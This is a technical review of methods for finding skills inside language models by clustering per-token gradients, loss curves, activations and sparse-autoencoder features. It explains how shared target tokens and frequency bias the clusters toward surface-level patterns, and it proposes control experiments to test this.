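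The calculation also ignores the loss filter, which should favour common skills further. If the small Pythia model had learned only the 1,000 most common skills and confidently predicted every token that needed one of them, those skills would fill the whole sample. The most common skill would have about 1,700 cases, the hundredth most common 12 and the thousandth one.

The power law describes how often the skill at each rank comes up, not what kind of skill it is, so it doesn't show that the common skills are surface-level. That conclusion also requires assuming that a narrow habit, such as closing a bracket, comes up far more often than any single piece of knowledge needed for, say, translation. This assumption is plausible for text like the Pile.

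### Samples without the filter

The low-loss filter is not the whole explanation, because surface-level clusters also predominate in a sample chosen without it. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, sampled 60,000 tokens from each of 13 parts of the Pile, or 780,000 in all. They clustered the tokens by susceptibility, a measure of how a model component responds when one token in context gets slightly more weight in the data. Most of the clusters captured patterns in punctuation, grammar, code or mathematical notation. A shortage of examples is not a complete explanation either. By the calculation above, a sample of this size would contain about 35 cases of the thousandth skill, more than the minimum of 20 that their method required for a cluster.

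Even without the filter, a sample would favour easy tokens, because they are the most common. Sampling equally from the 13 parts also gave small sources as much weight as large ones. One part, which supplied a thirteenth of the sample, consists of program-generated mathematics questions in highly repetitive formats.

The tokenizer also affects the mix of tokens. Wang, Baker and colleagues sorted tokens into eight kinds, including parts of words, spacing, brackets and numbers, and found that spacing was the most frequent kind in some sources, such as code from GitHub. Their tokenizer has only 5,000 tokens and often treats each space separately, whereas Pythia's has single tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces. An indent of eight spaces can therefore count as eight predictions with their tokenizer but only one with Pythia's.

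*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* offers weaker evidence from 12,600 tokens of Wikipedia. For each direction in parameter space, it discards the tokens whose loss along that direction rose during training, which is just over half of them on average. This selects for improvement, so a token can stay in even if its final loss is high. The clusters still correspond to grammatical constructions, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. But the automatic labels rely on the target token, the three tokens before it and their parts of speech, so they could hardly identify a broader task even if a cluster contained one.

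Both studies show that surface-level clusters can appear without the filter, but they used signatures and clustering algorithms different from QDG's, so we can't tell from them how much the filter contributed to the 2023 results. Measuring the filter's effect would mean running QDG again on the same model with 10,000 tokens whose losses lay between, say, 1 and 3 bits. If most of the new clusters still grouped samples with the same target token, the filter could explain little of that pattern, and the cause would have to lie in the text, the model or the gradients.

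## Why gradients of the same target token look alike

Clustering by gradient would tend to produce clusters with a single target token even in a perfectly balanced sample, because the first step in calculating every gradient uses the target. Some algebra shows how strong this effect is and what else two predictions must share for their gradients to match.

### The error at the output scores

A language model's last step gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to these scores, known as the error signal, is simple:

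error signal = predicted probabilities − (1 at the target token, 0 elsewhere)

Suppose the target token is ")" and the model gives it a probability of 0.95 and a comma the remaining 0.05. The error signal is −0.05 at the bracket, +0.05 at the comma and 0 everywhere else, so a training step would raise the bracket's score and lower the comma's. The negative entry at the target is always as large as the positive entries combined. If the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01, the error signal would have the same pattern at a fifth of the size, and QDG's normalization removes that difference in size. The normalized error signal then reflects only the target and its competitors, the tokens that share the remaining probability.

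Let q_k be competitor k's share of the probability that the target did not get, so that the shares add up to 1, and let r_k be the same for a second prediction. If both predictions have the same target, the cosine between their error signals is

cosine = (1 + Σ q_k r_k) / √((1 + Σ q_k²)(1 + Σ r_k²))

If the targets are different tokens a and b, −q_b − r_a replaces the 1 in the numerator, where q_b and r_a are the weights that each prediction gives to the other's target. The values below are calculated from these formulas for idealised cases, not measured in a model.

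| Targets | Competitors | Cosine | Angular similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same | many weak ones | near 1 | near 1 |
| the same | ten equal ones each, none in common | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| the same | one each, different | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| different | one each, the same | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| different | unrelated | 0 | 0.5 |
| "4" and "5" | "5" and "6" respectively | −0.5 | 0.33 |
| different | each is the other's only competitor | −1 | 0 |

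The formulas also imply that the cosine between two error signals is at least 0.5 when they share a target and at most 0.5 when they don't. So at the output scores, a pair with different targets can never be more alike than a pair with the same target, regardless of how the model reached its predictions.

### How the target reaches the other layers

A linear layer multiplies an input vector by a matrix of weights. At a single position in the text, the gradient for each weight is one entry of the layer's input times one entry of the error signal that arrives at its output. It follows that

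cosine of gradients = cosine of error signals × cosine of inputs

If two error signals have a cosine of 0.5 and their inputs have a cosine of 0.8, the gradients have a cosine of 0.4. If either of the first two cosines is zero, the gradients are at right angles.

The unembedding is a layer of this kind, and its error signals are the ones in the table. QDG leaves out the unembedding's own gradient, but the error signals for all earlier layers still pass back through the unembedding's weights, so they also depend on the target token.

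*Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) works out the error signal that reaches each layer. Each token has an output vector in the unembedding, which the model compares with its final internal vector to get that token's score. The error signal that leaves the unembedding is a weighted sum of these output vectors, with a negative weight for the target and positive weights for the other tokens. A transformer adds each layer's output to a running total, and the same connections carry the error signal back to every earlier layer. *Backward Lens* describes the target as dominating the weighted sum, which is right when the competing tokens are many and weak, but a single strong competitor has a weight equal in size to the target's.

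They also looked for the target in real gradients by converting the error signals inside GPT-2 and Llama 2 back into tokens. They used 100 factual prompts with new answers to insert, such as "Paris" after "Obama grew up in". For that example, the signals in most layers of a small GPT-2 corresponded to "Paris", and some others corresponded to related words such as "Macron". In the largest GPT-2, the target consistently ranked at the extreme end of the vocabulary when the signal at the prompt's last token was converted. These measurements cover only the MLP layers, and the derivation ignores layer norm. Unlike QDG's tokens, the inserted answers were also not ones the model already predicted confidently. This last difference matters less than it seems, because confidence changes the length of the error signal, and the direction depends on the target and its competitors.

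The unembedding changes the numbers in the table unless all output vectors have the same length and are at right angles to one another. Related tokens tend to have similar output vectors. If the vectors for "4", "5" and "6" were evenly spaced along a line, the step from "4" to "5" would be the same as the step from "5" to "6", and the −0.5 in the table would become 1. Two targets that are each other's only competitor would stay at −1, because their signals are the same difference with opposite signs. So different targets can have similar error signals below the unembedding, but only if the tokens are related in certain ways.

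The product rule is more complicated for text with several positions, because a prediction depends on earlier tokens through attention. Each layer's gradient is then a sum of contributions from many positions, and comparing two gradients means adding up the products for every pair of positions. The final position supplies the whole gradient only in the last MLP layer. Katz and colleagues found that most other positions contributed very little. In the largest GPT-2, the main contributions came from the prompt's subject in the early layers and from the prompt's last token around the second quarter of the layers. Two gradients can therefore also be similar because of an earlier token, such as the opening bracket or the previous number in a list. But the error signals at those earlier positions also derive from the one at the output, and the target generally ranked near the extreme in them too.

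### Why a shared target is not enough

The gradients for two closing brackets will be nearly unrelated if the layers' inputs are unrelated, even though the target is the same. The members of a single-target cluster must therefore usually have something else in common, such as similar preceding text or similar features active inside the model. This fits with the coherent reasons that Michaud and colleagues saw behind most of their single-target clusters. The derivation shows that gradients give extra weight to a shared target, but it doesn't show that the clusters are artefacts. A cluster of brackets could form because of a common mechanism, the common target, or both.

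The target token and the mechanism that predicts it are also hard to separate in principle. A mechanism that closes brackets has to raise the score of ")", so the direction of that token's output vector is part of what the mechanism does. A shared target is misleading only when the method groups two different mechanisms that raise the same score. That may have happened in the cluster of "to" before a verb, whose circuit had two partly separate routes.

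Separating examples of the same skill seems a more serious error for finding skills than grouping different skills that share a target token. Suppose a model uses the same machinery to translate two words from French, one into "house" and the other into "quickly". The inputs to that machinery might be quite similar, but if the competing tokens are also unrelated, the error signals are nearly orthogonal and the gradients hardly match. Gradient clustering therefore has difficulty grouping examples of a task that spans many target tokens, even if the model handles the task with a single mechanism. This could largely explain why so few clusters correspond to human-named tasks.

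Multitask sparse parity, the artificial problem whose subtasks Michaud and colleagues knew in advance, is an extreme case of this effect. It has only two answers, odd and even, so the error signals for different answers have a cosine of −1. Because the network's inputs are zeros and ones and its hidden neurons never produce a negative output, the sign of the error signals' cosine carries through every layer. The cosine between two inputs' gradients is therefore never positive when their answers differ, even if they belong to the same subtask, and never negative when their answers match.

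QDG should therefore tend to split each subtask into an odd group and an even group, although the network presumably handles both with the same neurons. The published cluster sizes can't confirm this, because splitting every subtask in half would leave their slope unchanged. Inputs from the same subtask still had more similar gradients on average, so the gradients in that network carried information about both the computation and the answer. A clustering algorithm can't determine which of these a researcher is interested in.

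Clusters with varied targets are better evidence of shared internals because a common target can't explain why their members were grouped. In the cluster of incremented numbers, one case's target is often another's competitor, which makes the error signals less similar. But number tokens probably have related output vectors, which could offset this. The nouns in the TinyStories cluster, such as "door", "wagon" and "letter", are less obviously related, so their grouping is harder to attribute to the output. The evidence would be stronger if someone had measured their output vectors and found them dissimilar.

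### What research on data attribution has measured

Data attribution is the study of which training examples shaped a model's prediction. Many attribution methods compare the prediction's gradient with those of training examples, so they have the same problem as QDG.

In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh and colleagues (2022) measured how gradient similarity changes with depth in a small network that sorts news articles into four classes. The average cosine similarity between two examples' gradients was 0.035 in the first layer, 0.075 in the second, 0.21 in the third and 0.23 in the last. They attributed the rise to logic that examples share in the later layers. The averages include pairs from the same class and pairs from different classes, so they don't show how much a shared label contributed. Yeh and colleagues limit their conclusion about the last layer to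 classification and note that it may not hold for models that generate text.

Yeh and colleagues proposed comparing the gradients of the word embeddings, at the input end of the model, instead of those in the last layer. These gradients still depend on the output label. In one test, a model had to decide whether the second sentence of a pair followed from the first or contradicted it. For two pairs that used "not" in a similar negation and had the same label, the gradients for "not" had a similarity of 0.34. For another two pairs, "not" again marked a negation but the labels differed, and the similarity was −0.12. Yeh and colleagues attribute the negative sign to the different labels. Their method also adds a dependence on the input, because it counts only words that appear in both examples.

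Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, dispute the choice of layer. In their tests on language models with up to 7 billion parameters, the middle attention layers gave better estimates of influence than the embeddings. They were looking for harmful training examples, such as mislabeled ones, and the best layer for that may not be the best for finding shared mechanisms. Changing the layer changes how much the target matters relative to the input, but the error signal also reaches the middle layers.

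Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct measurement in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*. They took questions from five benchmarks (trivia, reading, science, school mathematics and code) and rewrote each set in seven answer formats. Two formats used a binary judgment (True/False or Yes/No), four used a choice among four options (A–D, 1–4, W–Z or a–d), and one used JSON, a structured data format. This gave 35 datasets in which the task and the form of the answer varied independently. For 64 examples from each dataset, they computed the gradient of the loss on the answer, then compared the datasets pair by pair.

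Datasets with different tasks but the same class of format had a cosine of about 0.4. Datasets with the same questions but different classes of format had a cosine of about 0. The pattern held for eight models from four families, and it appeared at the earliest checkpoints of training that they tested. (These cosines include a correction for noise within each dataset, so they describe the datasets' common directions and are higher than the average cosine between two examples.)

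Kim and colleagues left out the embedding and unembedding parameters and concluded that overlap between answer tokens could not cause the similarity. The derivation above contradicts this, because the answer tokens still shape the error signal in every remaining layer. Two tasks that both call for "True" or "False" have the same two target tokens, which alone could produce some of the similarity.

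Sharing an answer token probably doesn't explain all of the alignment. Within the three classes, there are 21 ways to pair a format for one benchmark with a format for another, and only 7 pair a format with itself. If the other 14 had no alignment, the average could not exceed one third, even with perfect alignment among the 7. An average near 0.4 therefore suggests that formats with different answer tokens, such as A–D and 1–4, also align. The unembedding could still contribute to this alignment, because different tokens such as "True" and "Yes", or "A" and "a", may have similar output vectors.

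The result near zero could occur even if the model draws on the same piece of knowledge to answer a question in both formats. If "True" and "B" produce unrelated error signals, the product rule makes the gradients nearly unrelated regardless of any shared knowledge. The experiment shows that gradient similarity is a poor guide to shared tasks, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model has shared mechanisms for them. The gradients also cover whole answers, some of them several tokens long, so the figures don't apply directly to QDG's single tokens.

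This bias affects data selection in practice. Kim and colleagues examined the training examples picked by LESS, which selects data by gradient similarity to a target benchmark. For a multiple-choice benchmark, examples with letter answers were 3.7 times as common among those LESS picked as in the available data, even though none of that data came from the benchmark itself. The developers of LESS had argued that gradient similarity reflects the reasoning skills an example demonstrates, not just surface cues.

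Gradients can also group answers that are related but not identical. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes test cases where most of the nearest neighbours by gradient had completions in the same semantic category as the test case. In another case, one neighbour had the same completion and the rest had no clear relation to it. These are a few selected examples, and the semantic matches could equally arise because the model handles a category with one mechanism or because the category's tokens have similar output vectors.

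### Taking the target out

The easiest check would be to cluster the error signals alone, which can be computed from only the model's output probabilities and the target token. If the resulting clusters were nearly the same as QDG's, the full gradients would have added little. If the number sequences clustered together only with the full gradients, that would suggest the grouping depends on the model's internal layers. Repeating the check after passing the error signals back through the unembedding would show how much related output vectors contribute to the clusters.

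A stricter control is to compare gradients within one target token. A researcher could cluster the gradients of several thousand closing brackets and see whether the brackets that end function calls separate from those that end remarks in prose. The shared target can't explain any such separation. Competing tokens still could, since a bracket in code may compete with a comma and one in prose with the word "and". The researcher should therefore compare pairs of brackets with similar competitors, and should also check whether clustering the preceding text alone gives the same groups.

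Comparing only within a target can't reveal a skill that covers many targets, so a second control would remove the target's contribution and then cluster everything together. A simple version subtracts the average gradient for each target token from every gradient with that target. In the four number cases from the beginning, "4" and "42" each appear once as the next item in a sequence and once as the answer to a sum. Subtracting each number's average leaves the difference between its two uses. If gradients reflect those uses, the "4" in the shopping list should then resemble the "42" among the page numbers more than it resembles the "4" after "2 + 2 =". A real test would need many cases of each kind, with the same mix of uses for every number, because otherwise the subtraction would remove different things for different numbers.

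Subtracting the average gradient can remove more than the effect of the target token. If all closing brackets depend on one mechanism, that mechanism contributes to their average gradient, so the subtraction removes its contribution too. Another method is to replace the real error signal with a fixed one, and send it back through the model for every token. The resulting gradients would differ only because of the inputs and the paths through the model, but they would also include paths irrelevant to the actual prediction. Agreement between the two methods would be more convincing than either result alone.

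Michaud and colleagues do not report comparing gradients within a single target token or removing the target's direction. The corrections in the attribution studies address other problems. Yeh and colleagues and Vitel and Chhabra change which layers count, while Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, rescales the gradients of whole training examples to correct for directions in which the loss is especially sensitive. Kim and colleagues come closest by varying the answer format. They suggest that learned weights on the parameters might separate style from content, but leave that to future work. Until someone applies such a control to QDG's own tokens, we won't know how much shared target tokens bias its clusters.

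## Clustering loss curves, and predictions that use several skills

QDG puts every token in exactly one cluster, so it cannot show that a prediction used two skills. To predict the closing bracket after "12 + 30 = 42", for example, the model may use one mechanism to close brackets and another to recognise that a sum is finished. Suppose each mechanism adds a component to the gradient, the components are at right angles, and the bracket component is three times as large as the finished-sum component. A closing bracket in code has the same bracket component and a code component one third as large, so the cosine between the two bracket gradients is 0.9. A full stop after "7 + 5 = 12" has the same finished-sum component and a full-stop component three times as large, so the cosine between its gradient and that of the bracket after the sum is only 0.1.

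The bracket therefore ends up in the same cluster as other brackets. If every prediction that uses the mechanism for finished sums also uses a stronger one, no cluster will form around finished sums, however often the model recognises them. Asking for more clusters wouldn't help much. The algorithm might then separate brackets after sums from other brackets, and full stops after sums from other full stops, but the skill would be scattered across several clusters that all seem to be about punctuation.

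Gradients give extra weight to a shared target token, so the stronger component will often be a surface-level one, and skills that contribute modestly to many different targets are the most likely to disappear from the clusters.

### One skill or several?

How much this matters depends on how many predictions use more than one skill. The loss on a monogenic token should fall once, at the size where models acquire the quantum needed to predict it. Michaud and colleagues found such tokens, but the loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes, which they took as a sign that most are polygenic.

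They reached this judgement by inspecting many curves and give no count. They also had only one training run for each size, and they point out that an apparently sudden drop could therefore be noise. Noise could also break up a single drop and make a monogenic token look polygenic.

More fundamentally, learning may not be discrete. Michaud and colleagues call discreteness probably their riskiest assumption, and concede that for most tokens, a smooth process might be a simpler explanation than a large number of quanta. A curve made of many small steps looks much like a smooth one, so token losses alone can't show which explanation is right. If learning is smooth, a clustering algorithm divides a continuum, and the boundaries between clusters depend largely on the algorithm's settings.

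Newer evidence suggests that the loss on a single token usually does fall quite suddenly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed individual tokens while they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens. A typical loss curve started on a plateau, fell over a short interval and then levelled off. They fitted each curve with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function:

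loss at step t ≈ final level + drop × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))], where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

τ is the midpoint of the drop and λ is its steepness. In the examples shown from three runs with different random seeds, the loss on the same token fell at about the same time in each run, so noise is unlikely to explain these drops.

A single sigmoid can describe only one drop, so fitting one drop per token is compatible with the finding that most tokens are polygenic. Wang and colleagues use the sigmoid to extract the dominant learning event from a noisy curve and don't claim that losses follow it exactly. The fit ignores smaller drops before or after the main one and merges drops that happen close together. A token could therefore depend on several skills and still have one large drop, either because one skill matters most or because the model learned several at about the same time.

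*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) studied artificial problems where the number of units each task required was known. In one experiment, a network learned 64 parity tasks that each needed a single unit. The losses on individual tasks fell sharply but at different times, so the average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on the median task.

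In another experiment, each of 32 tasks combined two units, one of its own and one that it shared with other tasks. The answer was "false" only if both units gave "true". The lowest possible loss is 0.81 bits for a network that has learned neither unit, 0.5 bits with one, and zero with both. In one task that the researchers highlight, the network learned the task's own unit by step 750 and the shared unit by step 12,550. In between, the loss stayed close to 0.5 bits. The loss on a polygenic token should fall in steps like this if its skills are discrete and the model learns them at different times. However, this result comes from one task in one run, and the researchers note that one can't tell from the loss levels how the network represents the units.

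They then tried to recover units from a small transformer that had learned to write numbers in words, such as "three hundred forty six" for 346. They measured how much the training updates helped each prediction at each stage, and explained these measurements with a set of units. Each unit is either on or off for a given prediction and has its own schedule over training. This produced 13 units. In an executable model built from them, an average of 4.7 were active for each prediction. Assigning each prediction to only one unit would discard most of that description.

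The count of 4.7 depends on the researchers' choices. With a lower threshold for accepting a unit, the same measurements produced 22 units instead of 13, and some active units contributed nothing to the output. The on/off description also fitted only moderately well, explaining 45 to 53 per cent of the squared variation in each layer. A description with the same number of components that allowed graded and negative strengths explained 75 to 79 per cent. A more flexible description usually fits better, so the gap doesn't refute discrete units, but it does mean that the results support overlapping contributions more strongly than all-or-nothing ones. Minniti and colleagues have not tested the method on natural language.

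### What a loss curve can separate

Unlike gradients, loss curves have no built-in similarity when two predictions share a target token, such as a closing bracket. Each point on the curve is a single number that doesn't depend directly on which token was the target. If predictions clustered by loss curve still share a target, it is because the model learned them on a similar schedule.

A loss curve may contain too little information to distinguish many skills. Wang and colleagues sorted tokens into 40 groups according to when their loss fell. When they lined up the drops, the shapes were very similar in all the groups. If this holds generally, loss curves differ mainly in when the loss falls, where it starts and where it ends. Two unrelated skills that a model learns at the same time can then produce nearly identical curves. A single skill can also produce different curves, because it may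 account for most of the improvement on one token and very little on another.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, by Sara Kangaslahti, Elan Rosenfeld and Naomi Saphra, introduces POLCA, a method designed to separate skills that a plain loss curve mixes together. Training moves a model through a space with one dimension for each parameter. If two skills depend on movement in different directions, splitting the change in a token's loss by direction should give each skill its own curve.

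They choose the directions using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in every direction. At regular points in training, they find the direction of sharpest curvature among those at right angles to every direction already on their list, and add it to the list. Some of the sharpest directions reflect parameters swinging back and forth rather than lasting progress, so the researchers drop any direction along which the average loss rises over training.

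Let b be one of these directions, with length 1, and let θ_t be the model's parameters at checkpoint t. To a first approximation, the change in the loss L on token x between checkpoints t and t+1 that is due to movement along b is

change along b ≈ ⟨b, ∇L(x; θ_t)⟩ × ⟨b, θ_{t+1} − θ_t⟩

The angle brackets stand for the dot product. The first factor is the slope of the token's loss in direction b, which comes from the per-token gradient. The second is how far the model moved in that direction. Suppose a token's loss has a slope of 0.5 along b₁ and 0.8 along b₂. Early in training the model moves by −0.2 along b₁ and not at all along b₂, so the loss falls by 0.1, all of it due to b₁. Later it moves by −0.5 along b₂ only, and the loss falls by another 0.4. The plain loss curve contains both drops, whereas POLCA produces one curve for each direction, with one drop in each. (The full method adds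 a correction for curvature.)

The last step clusters the curves separately for each direction. It uses HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups without a preset number of clusters and leaves isolated points unassigned. The same token can therefore belong to one cluster along b₁, a different one along b₂ and none along b₃.

The target token still influences POLCA's clusters, because the slope in the formula comes from the same gradient that QDG uses. For example, a direction that mainly raises the score of the line break would lower the loss on many line breaks together. But two tokens can share a POLCA cluster if they behave alike along a single direction, whereas QDG compares their whole gradients.

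### Carrying in three-digit addition

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on a problem where they knew which skills to look for. They trained a 3-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to add pairs of three-digit numbers, and followed its loss on the four output digits of 1,250 sums, or 5,000 tokens. Each token has a position, from thousands to ones, and some tokens also require a carry. In 907 + 526 = 1433, the "3" in the tens place needs a carry because 7 + 6 is 13, but the "4" in the hundreds place doesn't because the tens digits add up to less than ten.

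Clustering the plain loss curves produced two clusters, which largely reflected the position of the digit. The model learned the positions at quite different times, so their curves were easy to tell apart. Carrying affected the curves much less. The table shows the purest carrying cluster for several signatures. Purity is the share of the cluster's tokens that need a carry. Recall is the share of all tokens needing a carry, excluding those HDBSCAN left unassigned, that are in the cluster.

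| Signature | Purity | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss curve | 0.514 | 0.771 |
| Loss change split by single parameters | 0.792 | 0.772 |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.902 | 0.655 |
| POLCA without the curvature correction | 0.948 | 0.767 |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 0.736 |

These figures leave out clusters that mainly concern carries into the thousands place, where a carry just means that the first digit is 1. If the digits are random, about 47 per cent of the tokens in the tens and hundreds places need a carry. A cluster of all the tokens in those two places, whether or not they need a carry, would therefore have a purity of about 0.47, and the plain loss curves did barely better than that.

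Here, clustering by one signature per token missed a real skill, carrying. Reliable addition requires it, and nearly half of the tokens in the tens and hundreds places needed a carry. The model and the sums were the same for every row of the table. With plain loss curves, the clusters reflected a digit's position, which is a surface-level pattern, and missed the carrying. Every token that needs a carry also has a position, and position had the stronger effect on the curve.

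The choice of directions mattered less than splitting the loss at all. Random directions gave a purity of 0.902, well above the 0.792 from splitting the loss by single parameters. However, that comparison used only the 50 parameters that were largest at the end of training, so it may understate how well splitting by single parameters can work. The Hessian directions were much better at finding late learning. Among the POLCA clusters, 35.5 per cent changed most sharply after step 1,000, when the average loss had flattened out, compared with 3.1 per cent for random directions and none for plain loss curves.

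Some features of the experiment favour POLCA. The researchers clustered the plain loss curves once but the POLCA curves up to 50 times, once per direction, and reported the purest cluster. Chance can't explain a purity of 0.973, since a cluster had to contain at least 150 tokens, and a random one of that size would almost never reach even 0.65. But a researcher without labels wouldn't know which direction to examine. The researchers also chose the clustering settings and the type of direction by how well they worked on this problem, so POLCA may do worse on an unfamiliar problem.

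POLCA's filter may also contribute to the high purity. It removes tokens whose loss along a direction rose during training, which here was an average of 2,361 of the 5,000. A direction that makes the model more inclined to carry would probably reduce the loss on tokens that need a carry and increase it on many that don't. The filter could then remove many of the tokens that don't need a carry before HDBSCAN starts. Even so, the separation would still come from splitting the loss by direction, which a plain loss curve doesn't do.

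### Wikipedia and the effect of the labels

For the English experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a 3-layer model with 40 million parameters on about 115 million tokens of Wikipedia. Plain loss curves produced only two clusters. One contained noun continuations, such as the later parts of "Silesian" and "dioceses", and the other contained padding, the filler tokens that bring short texts up to a fixed length.

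POLCA produced a wider range of clusters, many of them grammatical. Along one direction, it separated appositive noun phrases, which rename the thing just mentioned (as in "A diaeresis, a type of diacritic"), from other phrases that follow a comma, such as items in a list. The two clusters' curves mirrored each other, so movement that helped with one kind of phrase tended to hurt the other. If the label is right, the appositive cluster captures more than a nearby cue, because a comma can introduce either kind of phrase. However, two of the three examples nearest the cluster's centre follow a colon in a title, as in "Tin Woodman of Oz: A Faithful", so the colon may account for part of the separation.

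Surface-level patterns were still common. The paper shows 16 POLCA clusters from six directions, and five consist of repeated line breaks or padding. Two more have a single target token, "of" in one and a comma in the other. Line breaks formed a cluster along three of the six directions, so letting a token join several clusters can produce the same simple pattern more than once. The addition experiment shows that splitting the loss can uncover a hidden skill, but in English text the clusters that simpler methods find were still there after the split.

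It is hard to tell from the labels whether POLCA also found anything broader, because they are based on the parts of speech of the target token and the three tokens before it. For each of these four positions, the researchers looked for the smallest set of parts of speech that covered 70 per cent of the cluster, and rejected labels that needed more than two. They then refined the remaining labels by hand, using the most common tokens and the ten examples nearest the cluster's centre. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label. The researchers acknowledge that the rest may well contain other interpretable skills.

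Suppose one cluster contained words that the model had translated from French. Their parts of speech would vary, so the cluster would probably receive no label. If most of them were nouns after an article, the cluster would get a label about nouns, and the translation would go unnoticed.

The part-of-speech labels that the researchers used for English would also have missed carrying, the skill that best demonstrates the value of their method, because the digits of a sum are all numerals whether or not they need a carry. In the addition experiment, the researchers recognised the carrying cluster because they had calculated in advance which tokens needed a carry.

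The grammatical labels could also be accurate. A small model trained only on Wikipedia probably learns a lot of grammar and little translation or arithmetic, so even a perfect method might find grammatical clusters. The paper doesn't report how often random groups of tokens would qualify for a simple label, so it is hard to know how much the 22 labelled directions mean. Nouns and punctuation are common in Wikipedia, so a group with only a slight excess of them might qualify.

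Minniti and colleagues used a stricter check for their number-naming units. They chose the best description of each unit using one set of predictions, then tested on a separate set whether it identified the predictions that activated the unit. Six of the 13 descriptions reached an F1 score of at least 0.7, where F1 combines purity and recall and 1 is perfect. This test can expose a label that fits only the examples nearest a cluster's centre. But they took their descriptions from a list based on the known structure of number names, with entries such as "after hundred". No such list exists for ordinary text, and writing one would mean naming the skills in advance, which clustering was supposed to make unnecessary.

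## Clustering activations and sparse features

Computing a per-token gradient or loss requires the target token, whereas the model computes activations from the preceding text alone. Its activations at the end of "2 + 2 =" are the same whether the text continues with "4", "four" or "5". When activations are used as the signature, the target can therefore affect the clusters only through the model's prediction of it.

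The preceding text, especially the last token the model has read, has a more direct effect. The first layer receives that token's embedding, and later layers gradually add information about the context and about what may come next. An activation mixes these, so surface-level patterns can enter it from the input as well as the output.

The eight invented predictions from the beginning show the difference. The four closing brackets follow "total", "names", "900" and "42", so an algorithm that grouped activations by the last token read would put them in different clusters. It would group the two sums together because both end in "=", and the result would look like an arithmetic cluster. But the same cluster would include a line of code that breaks off after "width =", because the grouping depends only on the equals sign.

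### Clusters of whole activations

*Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) clustered the activations of BERT, an older model trained to fill in missing words. The lower layers mostly produced groups of superficially similar words, and the higher layers produced more groups of words related by meaning.

A more recent, informal experiment used k-means to sort nearly 25 million activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into 64 clusters, then repeatedly split each cluster in two until there were 2,048. The activations came from running the model on texts from the Pile. Some of the first 64 clusters had recognisable themes, such as adjectives, place names and biomedical terms. A cluster of nouns later divided into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. The word "in" had several clusters, including one for "in" after a verb and one for "in" in medical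 text. Other splits made little sense, including one that left forms of "to be" on both sides.

Many of these clusters group different tokens, but they mostly reflect the word the model has just read. Knowing that this word names an object, for example, tells us little about what the model is doing with it.

To measure how coherent the clusters were, the experimenter gave another language model two sets of 20 short passages, each with a token marked. One set came from a single cluster and the other from 20 different clusters. It identified the single-cluster set about 97 per cent of the time, compared with about 79 per cent when the sets came from the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The comparison favoured the clusters, because each of the 64 clusters had about 161,000 passages from which to take the best 20, while the average feature had 39. Twenty passages that all mark the word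 "in" would also be easy to recognise, so a high score doesn't mean that a cluster captures anything deeper than a shared token.

In a second test, the experimenter replaced the activation at the last token of a prompt with a vector in the direction of a cluster's centre, keeping the original distance from the average activation. After "import java", the unmodified model continued with ".io.InputStream", which belongs to Java's standard library. One cluster consisted mostly of the token "org" in lines that import Java code. With the vector for that cluster, the model instead generated ".jboss.modules.ModuleIdentifier" and then imported "org.junit.Test". Another prompt ended mid-sentence, after "was". With the vector for a cluster of sentence-ending full stops, the model began a new sentence with a capital letter.

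In both cases, the model continued as if the last token had been the one associated with the cluster. This shows that the cluster centres contain information the model uses, which a list of similar passages can't show. But in these two examples, that information is the identity of the last token. A cluster centre that made the model translate or add, whatever the last token was, would be evidence of a skill.

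### Why common tokens are cheap to encode

An SAE's dictionary can hold thousands or millions of features. Because the SAE represents each activation as a sum of several features, the prediction of a closing bracket can share one feature with other closing brackets and another with finished arithmetic problems. The tokens that activate a feature most strongly form its cluster, and a person or another language model reads them to name the feature.

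A standard SAE turns an activation a into a list of feature strengths f, and then turns f back into an approximation â:

f = ReLU(W_enc(a − b) + c)

â = W_dec f + b

W_enc and W_dec are matrices and b and c are vectors, all learned in training. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The training objective combines the error of the approximation with a penalty on the strengths:

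loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The penalty keeps most strengths at zero. Many newer SAEs drop it and instead limit the number of features that can be active at once. Either way, the objective averages over individual tokens and contains nothing about tasks.

Suppose an activation has a component of strength s in the direction of one feature, at right angles to everything else in it. If the SAE lacks that feature, the component adds s² to the error. If it has the feature and gives it strength f, the cost is (s − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = s − λ/2. If a share p of tokens has this component, the feature reduces the average loss by

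saving = p × (s − λ/2)², provided that s is greater than λ/2

Suppose that "the" makes up 5 per cent of the text and its identity contributes a component of strength 0.7. One token in a thousand comes just before the answer to a sum, and recognising that position contributes a component of strength 0.3. With λ at 0.2, a feature for "the" reduces the average loss by 0.018, which is 450 times the reduction of 0.00004 from a feature for sums. These invented figures show why an SAE with limited space would encode common tokens first. At this λ, a component weaker than 0.1 would get no feature, however large the dictionary.

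The formula favours surface-level token patterns only if they are both common in the data and prominent in the activations. A feature for French text could also save a lot if the data contained enough French and the language strongly affected activations.

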